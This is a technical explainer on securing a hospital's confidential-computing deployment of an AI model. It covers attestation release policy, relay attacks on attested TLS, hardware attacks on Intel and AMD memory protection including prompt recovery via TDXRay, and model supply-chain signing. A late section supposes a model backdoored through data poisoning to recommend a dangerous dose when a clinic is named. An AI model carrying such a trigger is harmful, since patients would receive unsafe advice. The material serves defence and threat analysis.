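The relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways, for which *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence, forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier beforehand and shows it to each relying party. A passport saves time but can go out of date. If it lasts 24 hours, a machine whose firmware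 lost approval in the morning can still pass in the evening. Background checks suit the hospital better because its machines rarely restart and a few seconds' delay matters little.

### The release policy

The broker should release the key to the weights only if all of these conditions hold:

- The signature leads back to the processor maker's root key, and the maker hasn't revoked any certificate in between.
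- The evidence contains the nonce that the broker sent to this VM less than a minute ago.
- The measurement matches the current guest image or the one before it, both of which the hospital has reviewed and rebuilt.
- The processor and every GPU run approved firmware versions.
- Debug mode is off, and every GPU is in confidential mode.
- The evidence covers the VM's public key and the reports from all its GPUs.
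- The processor is on the list for one of the two sites, although a list of chips doesn't prove who has physical possession of them.

The hospital's application applies the same conditions before it sends records, with its own nonce and its own copy of the reference values.

### One statement about the processor and the GPUs

The processor's report describes the confidential VM but not the GPUs. Each GPU signs a separate report about its own firmware and mode. Checking the reports separately can show that a VM and a GPU are both sound, but not that the VM is using that GPU. The operator could take the GPU report from a well-configured card in another server while the VM uses a card with flawed firmware. Putting the same nonce in both reports doesn't prevent this, because the operator can forward a nonce to any machine.

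The driver inside the VM can close the gap. When it sets up its encrypted session with a GPU, it confirms that the GPU that signed the report also holds the session keys. The VM then computes

value = Hash(nonce || VM public key || GPU report 1 || … || GPU report 8)

and asks the processor to sign the result. The VM sends the full GPU reports alongside, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the operator substitutes another card's report, the value no longer matches. This relies on the driver to check honestly, but the driver is part of the guest image, which the processor has measured.

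An incomplete binding can be as bad as none. GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, software for running confidential server clusters. Constellation tied a new machine's connection key to its TPM, but not to the PCR values that record what software the machine had started. An insider at the cloud provider could therefore add a machine they controlled to a customer's cluster.

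### Diversion

The hospital's application connects to the VM over TLS, the protocol that also protects websites. In a TLS handshake, the two sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret, and the server sends a certificate with its name and public key. The server then signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. Both sides derive the keys for application data from the shared secret and the record of the handshake.

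Attested TLS combines an ordinary certificate, which identifies the service, with attestation, which identifies the software. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that both checks can pass without protecting the client if they concern different machines.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) identifies this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft internet standard. Both put the evidence where the certificate would normally go, so the client never checks the server's name. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. If forty hospitals use the supplier's image, an attacker who breaks one machine's protection could divert all forty hospitals' records to that machine.

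The researchers used ProVerif, a tool for formally analyzing protocols. The user describes a protocol as a set of rules and states a security goal. ProVerif assumes that the attacker controls the network but can't break the encryption itself, then searches for a sequence of messages that defeats the goal. It can also prove that no such sequence exists within the model, which ordinary testing can't do.

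### Relay, and seven bindings that don't stop it

In a relay attack, the client checks evidence from the genuine machine but shares its encryption keys with the attacker. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed attestation during the TLS handshake. They had already fixed diversion in the version they started from, so their attacks are a separate problem.

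The simplest attack works when the evidence contains only the client's nonce. The hospital's application connects to the attacker, who is posing as the service. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine VM, collects fresh evidence and passes it back. The application accepts the evidence and encrypts the records with keys it shares with the attacker.

Adding the server's public key to the evidence makes the attack harder, because the attacker then needs the private key that the VM uses to sign the handshake. An attacker with a copy of that private key can still sign a different handshake and present the VM's genuine evidence, which contains the matching public key.

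The team tested seven bindings, and none stopped relay attacks.

| What the evidence contains | Where it appears |
| --- | --- |
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, earlier specification |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
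| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI up to version 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier draft internet standard |

Adding more values during the handshake can't fully solve the problem. The keys for application data depend on the record of the whole handshake, including the message that carries the evidence. To cover those keys, the evidence would have to contain a value computed from itself. At best, the evidence can cover the keys that protect the rest of the handshake, and at that point the client hasn't yet authenticated the server.

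### How serious the relay attack is

The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697*, as published by CVEFeed, covers only Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the record in the same sentence as Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Edgeless Systems published its own advisory about Contrast. The makers' replies differ widely, as Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recorded in September in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026).

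| Maker | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Declared its prototype vulnerable and archived it in July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July, but the researchers considered Contrast still vulnerable in September |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
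| Meta | No dated acknowledgement, and the researchers considered its updated specification still vulnerable |

In the talk summary *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar says that the vendors have acknowledged the relay attacks, so Meta may have replied privately. He adds that the security firm Trail of Bits missed the attacks in an extensive review of Meta's system. Under Meta's earlier specification, an attacker only had to forward a nonce. The updated one seems to be an improvement because the attacker also needs a stolen private key.

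How serious the remaining attacks are depends on how easily that key can leak. The Cocos AI flaw has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) shows that the score assumes a complex attack by someone with local access. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation owns a machine, argues that under its assumptions only a physical attack would expose the key.

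A bug in the guest image's TLS library could reveal the VM's TLS key over the network. Sardar and colleagues also describe a hardware failure in which some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, which might make a key guessable. A bug that leaks the VM's memory might expose records directly, but only those in memory at the time. A stolen key could let the attacker impersonate the VM on later connections until the VM replaces the key.

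The same researchers overstate their case when they call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because its score is higher than those of several hardware attacks. Two of the physical attacks in their comparison have no score. Their list of fourteen published records also includes three for a single Cocos AI flaw and at least one whose title describes a different problem, substituted images in Contrast. Sardar is also the first author of a competing protocol. None of this weakens the relay result, which other researchers have reproduced.

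Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* rightly notes that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation in general, though Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in saying so. A failure in the protocol still exposes the hospital's records as surely as a failure in the processor.

### Repairs

The main repair is to attest after the handshake, when the connection's final secrets exist. In the July 2026 version of the protocol by Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, the client first completes a normal handshake and checks the server's certificate. It then sends a request containing a nonce. Both sides use the nonce and a secret from their connection to compute an exported value. The VM puts

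Hash(public key || exported value)

in its evidence, and the client computes the same hash and compares.

Suppose an attacker sits in the middle, with one connection to the hospital and another to the VM. The two connections have different secrets, so the hospital might derive an exported value of 17 and the VM 42. The VM's evidence then covers 42 instead of 17, and the hospital's check fails. The client must not send any sensitive data until the check passes. It can repeat the check later on the same connection, which is useful for connections that stay open for days.

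This kind of attestation works best between two servers, according to *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar and Jones, 2026). Browsers don't give web pages access to the TLS secrets that the attestation needs, and the attestation fails if a proxy decrypts the traffic. Neither limit affects the hospital, because doctors' browsers connect to the hospital's application, which connects directly to the VM.

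A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main protocols, is still working on the standard. According to IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the group has adopted only a document on goals and use cases. Two rival protocols remain individual proposals, and both had new versions in September 2026. One, the proposal to attest after the handshake, still awaits a complete formal analysis. The other, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* by Sheffer (2026), keeps attestation inside the handshake, so the client knows what it is connecting to before the connection opens. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding contains no shared secret and so can't stop relay attacks. Sheffer's proposal also adds a later check for long connections, which they think makes the check during the handshake unnecessary.

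Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes version 0.9.0, which already lets TLS set up the connection and exchanges the attestation evidence separately.

TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, needs no changes to the application, its TLS library or its certificates. It attests that the server's temporary Diffie–Hellman key share for the current connection came from inside the VM, and it holds back the client's outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. The temporary key is separate from the certificate's private key, so someone who steals only the certificate's key can't complete the relay. Several older designs use one long-lived key for both purposes, so stealing that key is enough to complete it.

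TLSLatch can't help if an attacker has the service's certificate key and also controls a machine that passes attestation but has memory the attacker can read. With TLSLatch, small requests finished 57% to 66% sooner than with an existing system that nests one encrypted connection inside another. The team tested it on servers with Chinese Hygon processors, so the hospital would need a version for Intel or AMD.

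Whichever protocol it chooses, the hospital should also keep ordinary certificates. It can issue one to the VM at each site, for a private key that the VM generated. A machine elsewhere with the same software wouldn't have either site's key, so diverting connections to it would fail. The VM can keep its key in an isolated virtual TPM, as *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link* recommends, so that an attacker who breaks into the guest can't copy it.

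### Public logs of approved software

A matching measurement is useful only if the reference value belongs to trustworthy software. The hospital can check this by reviewing the source code and rebuilding the image. Millions of phone users can't do that, and a provider could secretly connect one of them to a machine running a different image. A public log makes this much harder. The provider publishes the measurement of every approved image in the log, which it can add to but not change, and customers' devices refuse any machine whose measurement isn't in it.

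Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of a million entries has about 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof takes about 640 bytes. Changing an old entry would change the root. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so customers or independent observers have to compare roots.

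Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known example. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Gu, Chen and colleagues note that it uses Apple's own chips, secure and measured boot, attestation and a public software log instead of customers' confidential VMs. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software is in that log.

At launch, Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it and to give researchers tools for examining it. A harmful image could therefore run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could study it. Apple released source code for only some components, so outsiders can inspect the software but, unlike the hospital with its guest image, can't rebuild all of it from source. Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a customer has no second company to rely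 on if Apple is dishonest.

Private Processing also checks its software against a public record kept by another company. Such a record does not stop the relay attack, because the genuine VM is running the published software while the attacker reads the message. In Alibaba's Confidential MaaS, a gateway decrypts the outer TLS connection, but the request inside has a second layer of encryption that the confidential VM decrypts. Alibaba publishes the client software, so customers can at least examine how their side establishes the keys.

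The supplier should log its guest images too. The hospital could then see whether it is getting the same image as other customers, and if the supplier made an image to copy one hospital's records, there would be a permanent entry for it in the log.

### Common mistakes in verifiers and key brokers

Some verifiers accept old evidence. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes an open-source attestation system that used the same nonce every time instead of a new random number. An attacker with root on a monitored machine could save a good report and reuse it. A related mistake is to treat a missing value as a correct one. According to one of Cocos AI's August advisories, rated 9.1 in severity, its software could accept AMD evidence in which the field for the nonce and key was empty. A test suite should include evidence with each field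 removed and with wrong values.

Debug mode lets the host read the VM's memory so that developers can find faults. It is easy to overlook because the processor is still genuine, the signature is valid and the measurement can match the approved image, since the debug setting is in a separate field. A verifier that compares only measurements will release the key to a machine whose operator can read the key.

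Over-broad reference values leave old flaws available to attackers. Suppose the supplier issues an image every month and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, independently of the others. If the broker accepts the last twelve, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%,

and a hostile operator can choose which one to start. If it accepts only the last two, the chance is about 4%. The hospital needs two so that it can return to the previous image when an update fails. It should remove the older one immediately if someone finds a security flaw in it. Removing an image doesn't take back a key that a running VM already has, so the operator also has to restart those machines, and the supplier should change the key if it may have leaked.

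The broker itself needs checking. Contrast has a coordinator that does a similar job, and GitLab's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) explains how an attacker could start a second coordinator with an approved configuration but a secret seed chosen by the attacker. If the attacker also redirected network traffic, a customer updating the coordinator's settings could accept the false one, because by default the software didn't compare the new root certificate with the old one. Attestation alone couldn't distinguish the two coordinators, since both ran approved software.

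An administrator who can override the broker's policy can defeat every condition on the list, usually through an emergency procedure that nobody has used for years. Requiring two people to approve each change helps if they work for different organisations and the broker enforces the rule in software. A stronger protection is to split the key to the weights into two random-looking shares, one held by the independent company and the other by the supplier. Each releases its share only after doing its own check of the VM. No single administrator could then obtain the weights from the key service, but a machine couldn't start unless both organisations' services were working.

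## When the hardware protection itself is broken

In the hospital's matrix, a compromised processor exposes both the weights and the records, and lets an unapproved model answer in place of the approved one. Since 2025, researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's confidential computing several times. Some attacks require opening the server and fitting a small circuit board beside a memory module. Others need only control of the host's software, which a dishonest cloud provider already has and a tenant can gain by breaking out of its isolation.

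### Two gaps in memory encryption

Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The same data gives different ciphertext at another address because the address is one of the inputs to the encryption.

Suppose a program writes each patient's test result to the same memory address, where "positive" always encrypts to 83 and "negative" to 21. Someone watching that address sees 83, 21, 21, 83 for four patients. Without breaking the encryption, they can tell that the first and fourth patients had the same result. If they also know the first patient's result from elsewhere, they can work out the other three.

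Besides using deterministic encryption, which helps an attacker read data, these processors don't check freshness, meaning whether the ciphertext they read is the latest version. This helps an attacker change data by restoring an old version. Suppose a patient's record in memory lists no known allergies, and a doctor then adds a severe one. If an attacker restores the old ciphertext, it still decrypts, and the model advises as if the allergy didn't exist.

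Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write and protected against the replay of old data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *Poster* that Intel gave up both features to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that microcode updates, which change a processor's built-in instructions, can't alter the encryption engine, so these gaps will remain for the life of the hardware.

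### Reading and altering the memory bus

An interposer is a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can read or alter the data passing through. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, affects servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory generations in common use. According to the researchers, a switch makes the board redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

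The attack was used in two ways, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. On Intel's SGX, the attackers copied a trusted enclave's ciphertext into their own enclave, which let them recover the data. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed it while a VM with a backdoor was starting, so the security processor attested the backdoored VM as genuine. The attack doesn't directly apply to Intel's TDX or to DDR5 memory.

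A month later, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 and only observes memory traffic. An earlier estimate put the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

Their main target was the key that signs attestation evidence on Intel processors. To make a signature, the software picks a secret random number and processes it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits selects one entry from a table of precomputed values; a four-bit group, for example, selects from 16 entries. The software writes the selected entry to memory, and because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match its ciphertext to an entry and learn those bits. Once they had the whole number, they could calculate the private key from the finished signature, so they needed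 only one signature.

The machine the attackers targeted had all of Intel's updates and the best attestation status. With the machine's signing key, they could sign a report describing any software on any computer, including one with no protection. They also presented NVIDIA's evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a coding notebook and a language model front end, entirely outside confidential computing, and both still passed attestation.

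The hospital's verifier guards against GPU reports borrowed from another machine by requiring the processor to sign a hash of the reports. This check wouldn't stop the attacker, who can forge the processor's signature over any hash.

AMD's newest processors have ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory. It does not stop a board attached to the memory itself from reading that ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used such a board to extract signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library inside a confidential VM on one of these processors. The library's code was constant-time, meaning it took the same steps whatever the secret was, but it still wrote values to memory that depended on the secret.

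### Dropped writes

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack that changes what a DDR5 server reads from its memory. The attack uses a board that costs $159 in parts and can be installed in minutes. The rest runs in software, so the attacker needs to visit the server only once.

The board corrupts selected write commands so that the memory module discards them, and it blocks the alert that would otherwise reach the processor. The old contents stay in memory and decrypt as if they were new. A protected VM on Intel's or AMD's platform may therefore keep using old data that the attacker has chosen.

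The damage on TDX went further. The TDX module, Intel's trusted program, keeps an encrypted page table for each VM and fills every new table with empty entries. When the researchers dropped those writes, the table kept entries that they had prepared. Their own VM could then reach any address in the server's memory. They used this access for two demonstrations:

- They changed a victim VM's settings. The settings are encrypted with a key the attacker doesn't have, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to noise, with a 50% chance per attempt of switching debug mode on. On average this takes two attempts. The host can then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original settings.
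- They replaced the measurement of their own VM with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then issued a valid report for a VM that could contain any backdoor.

Before the VM receives anything secret, the key broker and the hospital both check that debug mode is off, but the attacker switches it on after these checks.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory and switched on debug mode only in TDX's default setting, logical integrity. A stronger optional setting, cryptographic integrity, detects data written under another VM's key. It doesn't prevent the forged measurement, because in that attack the attacker's VM writes under its own key.

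The hospital should still ask for the stronger setting, but it would solve only part of the problem. An attacker who can forge a measurement doesn't need to break into the genuine VM, because the key broker would send the key to the weights to a false one, and the hospital would then send its records there too. The list of approved processors wouldn't help if the board is in one of the approved servers.

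None of these boards accesses the GPU's memory. But the driver in the VM holds the session keys for traffic to the GPU, so an attacker who can read the VM's memory should be able to decrypt that traffic too.

### Prompts recovered by the host

A dishonest provider may be able to bypass the hardware protection without physically tampering with the server. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered users' prompts from a confidential VM on Intel hardware using only the host's software.

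The leak occurs when the model server turns text into tokens. The server looks up the text in a large table to find each token's number, and different text leads to different places in memory. TDX hides the contents of those places but not which ones the VM accesses. The host can temporarily block pages of the VM's memory, using a function meant for moving VMs between servers, and see which page the VM tries to access next. It can then narrow the location down to 64 bytes by timing its own failed attempts to read the same memory. From the sequence of locations, the host can work out the sequence of tokens.

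The researchers tested this on 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles, each of which the VM processed only once. They scored each recovered question *P′* against the original *P* by

1 − *d*/max(|*P*|, |*P′*|),

where *d* is the number of characters that somebody would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and |*P*| is the length of *P*. If "chest pain" comes back as "chest gain", *d* is 1 and the score is 90%.

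| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score for the questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with a score below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles that revealed the US Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles that revealed complete credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |

A user would hardly notice the attack, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma. Running the model on a GPU doesn't help, because tokenization normally happens on the main processor. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only the model's vocabulary, which companies usually leave unchanged when they adapt a public model.

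The test conditions favoured the attacker. The VM had one processor core and ran a small model, and the detailed evaluation covered one serving program, llama.cpp. A server handling many requests at once would probably give a noisier trace. The attacker also has to find where the VM keeps its vocabulary table. For Llama, this took about six hours and thousands of the attacker's own prompts, though Hornetz and colleagues mention faster methods that use fewer prompts. The hospital's VM accepts requests only from the hospital's application, so the cloud provider would need a doctor's account to send prompts, or another way to locate the table.

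The tests covered only Intel hardware. AMD's SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop a hypervisor from monitoring page accesses, so choosing AMD wouldn't avoid this type of leak.

### A table that the security processor never filled in

AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of page owners when the server starts. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that the host can misdirect those writes before they reach memory.

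AMD chips use one set of rules to route memory traffic inside the chip and another to route device traffic. The security processor sets the memory rules and locks them. The server's UEFI firmware, which AMD tells customers not to trust, sets the device rules. Researchers found that device rules take precedence when the two overlap. A malicious UEFI could therefore redirect the security processor's writes from memory to a device address, leaving part of the table that records which VM owns each page of memory empty. The hypervisor could then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI but no physical access.

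After AMD fixed the flaw, researchers from the same group found another way to do much the same thing. In *Mior* (2026), the misdirected writes go to a device that the attacker controls. The device returns the expected values when the security processor reads them back, so start-up appears to succeed. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack read and wrote a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, with ciphertext hiding on. The team also gave a malicious VM the measurement of a harmless one. They tested only one Zen 5 processor, but consider the two previous generations potentially affected. The attacker-controlled device in the tests was a graphics card, and a GPU server has several.

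A team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed *SKYFALL* in the same week of November 2026. The attack requires only control of the hypervisor. When a VM fails to start, parts of its saved state stay in the processor's cache, and the hypervisor can read them through a timing flaw. The team recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although it had modified the test VM to pause while the key was within reach. As of mid-November, AMD planned to send server makers firmware fixes for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. Each fix protects the hospital only once its provider has installed it.

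*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a deeper failure, in which software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors.

The first three assurances in the hospital's matrix all fail on an AMD server without the fix for Mior, although the matrix marks them as surviving a takeover of the host's software. The Hacker News lists a third attack, RMPocalypse from October 2025, that corrupts the same table during start-up, so the hospital should expect more such attacks.

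This record isn't a fair basis for judging Intel safer than AMD against the host's software. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes some of its start-up code, which helped them find the flaw.

### What each attack leaves standing

| Attack | Access needed | Assurance lost | Assurance left |
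| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | The server's DDR4 memory slots, with a board under €50 | Secrecy inside SGX enclaves, and true attestation on SEV-SNP | Those of TDX, and of servers with DDR5 |
| TEE.fail | The server's DDR5 memory slots, with equipment under $1,000 | True attestation on Intel, and secrecy of keys in use on Intel and AMD | Integrity of a genuine VM's memory, because the board only listens |
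| DDRop, with TDX's default setting | One visit to fit a $159 board to DDR5 memory, and the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and true attestation | None that depends on TDX in that server |
| DDRop, with cryptographic integrity | The same | True attestation | Secrecy and integrity of other VMs already running, against the attacks shown |
| TDXRay | The host's software, and some way to locate the vocabulary | Secrecy of prompts | Integrity of answers, and true attestation |
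| Fabricked and Mior | The hypervisor and UEFI, with a device for Mior | Secrecy, integrity and true attestation on SEV-SNP | None that depends on SEV-SNP in that server, until the provider installs the fix |
| Skyfall | The hypervisor | Secrecy of keys and other values that the processor is using | Integrity of the VM's memory, and true attestation |

All seven rows leave intact the assurances that the hospital checks on its own computers, such as those about the backup and the log.

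### Whether physical attacks count

AMD and Intel don't regard the interposer attacks as failures of their products. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025) for its server processors from the fourth Xeon generation to Xeon 6. Intel's guidance on memory encryption describes protection against someone with physical access as limited for confidentiality and absent for integrity and replayed data, so the company doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability. A hospital that checks its suppliers against CVE lists won't find this kind of weakness.

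The researchers answer that the scope doesn't match how people use the technology. Chuang and colleagues point to services, many of them in cryptocurrency, that chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. Anyone with a computer at home can join some of these networks by presenting valid attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary clouds, where confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the provider. They list three ways an attacker could reach the hardware: through employees and contractors with access to the racks, by tampering during delivery, and through legal compulsion.

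Intel documented the limit in 2021 and AMD in 2020, but their customers often hear a broader claim. The Hacker News, for example, introduces confidential computing as protection under which even someone with physical access sees only scrambled data. Buyers should rely on the technical documents, in which neither vendor has ever promised to keep out a provider willing to open the server.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) instead leaves the fix to the developer of the software inside the VM, who can prevent the leak by following Intel's guidance on side channels. In the hospital's service, that developer is the supplier.

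### Proving who holds the machine

Attestation proves what a machine is running but not where it is. With TEE.fail, an attacker can compromise a second-hand server at home and pass it off as one in a guarded data centre. Several schemes try to prevent this by proving which organisation holds the machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
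| AMD's VLEK | AMD, which issues signing keys tied to a registered cloud provider | AMD | In principle only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, who signs the machine's identifier | Intel | Built into Intel's own attestation software |
| *TEE Anchor* | Any organisation, which signs the processor's identifier | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, which its developer tested on Arm only in an emulator |
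| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Depends on the variant | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's evidence, and the TPM joins the TCB |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, in a shared register | Those in the register | Physical inspection and a majority vote for each addition |

With *TEE Anchor*, the verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the processor's identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate. A stolen signing key doesn't defeat this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. An attacker with a compromised server at home can forge only reports that carry the identifier of that server's processor. *TEE Anchor* adds about 5 milliseconds to each verification.

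The hospital's release policy already has a list of approved processors, which gives the same protection as the certificate if the list is correct. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists as the stricter option. The certificate adds a signed statement from the provider about where the entries came from, and it lets the provider withdraw a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. It takes 5 milliseconds, which is too little to justify omitting it on machines that rarely restart.

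None of these schemes covers physical attacks from inside the data centre. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes tampering before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. Such an attacker needs only one short visit to carry out DDRop.

### What better software can do

The supplier can defend against TDXRay by replacing the vocabulary table with one that the program searches in the same pattern whatever it is looking for. Hornetz and colleagues found that this lookup takes 53 to 369 times as long as an ordinary one. Each token still takes only microseconds. At an illustrative five microseconds per token, a 4,000-token record would take 20 milliseconds, which a doctor wouldn't notice. Shuffling the ordinary table with a secret random value takes less computation but gives weaker protection, because an attacker may find other patterns.

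The hospital could also tokenize the text itself and send the resulting numbers to the VM. The supplier would have to share its vocabulary, which is often public anyway. The answers should come back as numbers too, because the researchers say the attack could be adapted to responses. This would probably close the leak they demonstrated, but other lookups that depend on the prompt, such as a search for cached results, might still reveal information about it.

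Constant-access code doesn't protect against an interposer. The OpenSSL code that Chuang and colleagues broke was already constant-access, but deterministic encryption revealed the values it wrote.

Giving each machine its own key limits the data exposed when one machine is broken into. Secret Network, a blockchain service worth about $57 million at the time, gave all its machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which gave access to the whole network's confidential data. The hospital avoids this because the VM at each site already has its own private key.

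For the weights, separate keys achieve much less, because the key for either site opens the same model.

### Trust in the operator comes back

The hospital adopted confidential computing so that it wouldn't have to trust the cloud provider. But a certificate proving that the provider holds the server is useful only if the provider keeps people with interposers away from the machine, so the hospital still has to trust the provider.

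This trust is narrower than before. Any administrator with a remote login could read the records on an ordinary server from anywhere, whereas an attacker targeting a patched confidential VM has to get to one particular server, past locks, cameras and colleagues. The hospital can check some of these controls. Its contract could require a locked cage, two people for every visit, and a record of each memory module installed or removed. An inspector might find a board that is still in place, but KU Leuven warns that the attack itself leaves no trace, so an inspection after somebody has removed the board would probably find nothing.

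These measures protect against a dishonest technician, but not against a provider whose management decides to read the records or is legally ordered to, because the same management controls the locks and the cameras. If that is the hospital's main fear, current confidential VMs on rented servers can't protect against it.

The hospital could put the servers in its own building. That would protect the records from the provider's staff, but it would also give the hospital physical access to the machine that holds the supplier's weights, and the supplier would have to trust the hospital not to carry out the $159 attack. Whoever holds the server can attack both the records and the weights, so the hospital and the supplier need a holder they both trust. A cloud provider that would gain little from either may be the best choice available.

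## Protecting data and models that the hardware cannot judge

A confidential VM can pass every check in the release policy and still serve a harmful model, because attestation identifies the software a machine loaded but does not test whether it is safe. If somebody had trained the supplier's model to recommend a dangerous dose whenever a record mentions a particular clinic, the approved guest image would still load it and the processor would still sign a valid report. Confidential computing would also protect the harmful weights from tampering, just as it protects safe ones.

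Such a model has a backdoor. It behaves normally until a trigger, here the clinic's name, appears in its input. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding harmful examples to the training data.

In the hospital's service, the measurement doesn't even identify the weights, because they arrive as a separate encrypted file after the VM starts. Encryption with a check against alteration stops the host from forging a file. But if the supplier uses one key for several versions, the host can supply an old version.

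### From training data to a running model

A model passes through several stages on its way to the hospital, often on different companies' computers. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a proposal for recording a model's history, notes that a dishonest party can interfere at each stage. For example, a contractor might skip training steps to save money, or a site that distributes models might deliver a different one.

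| Stage | What an attacker can change | Record that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Documents or examples, before or after the supplier collects them | A hash of each dataset, but only for changes after somebody computed it |
| Training | The code, the settings or the data | A record of all three, made by a machine that the attacker doesn't control |
| Checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights | The saved file | A hash computed as training wrote the file |
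| Fine-tuning, further training on specialised examples | The examples or the starting checkpoint | A record that links both to the finished weights |
| Conversion to a smaller format | The weights, while converting them | A recipe exact enough for somebody else to repeat |
| Deployment | Any model file, or the choice of version | A signed list of files, checked as the model loads |
| Use | The weights in memory, for example through bit flips | None of the above, because the files don't change |

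### Signing the list of files

Besides its weights, a model usually includes a tokenizer file, which turns text into tokens, and a template file, which arranges the instructions and the user's question into one prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only some of these files, which lets an attacker change the template. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs blocks that attack.

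NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a standard way to sign models, which the company has used since March 2025 for the models it publishes in its catalogue. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model files are unchanged.

In a toy version, each file is a single number and its hash is the remainder after dividing by 97.

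| File | Contents | Hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 314159 | 73 |
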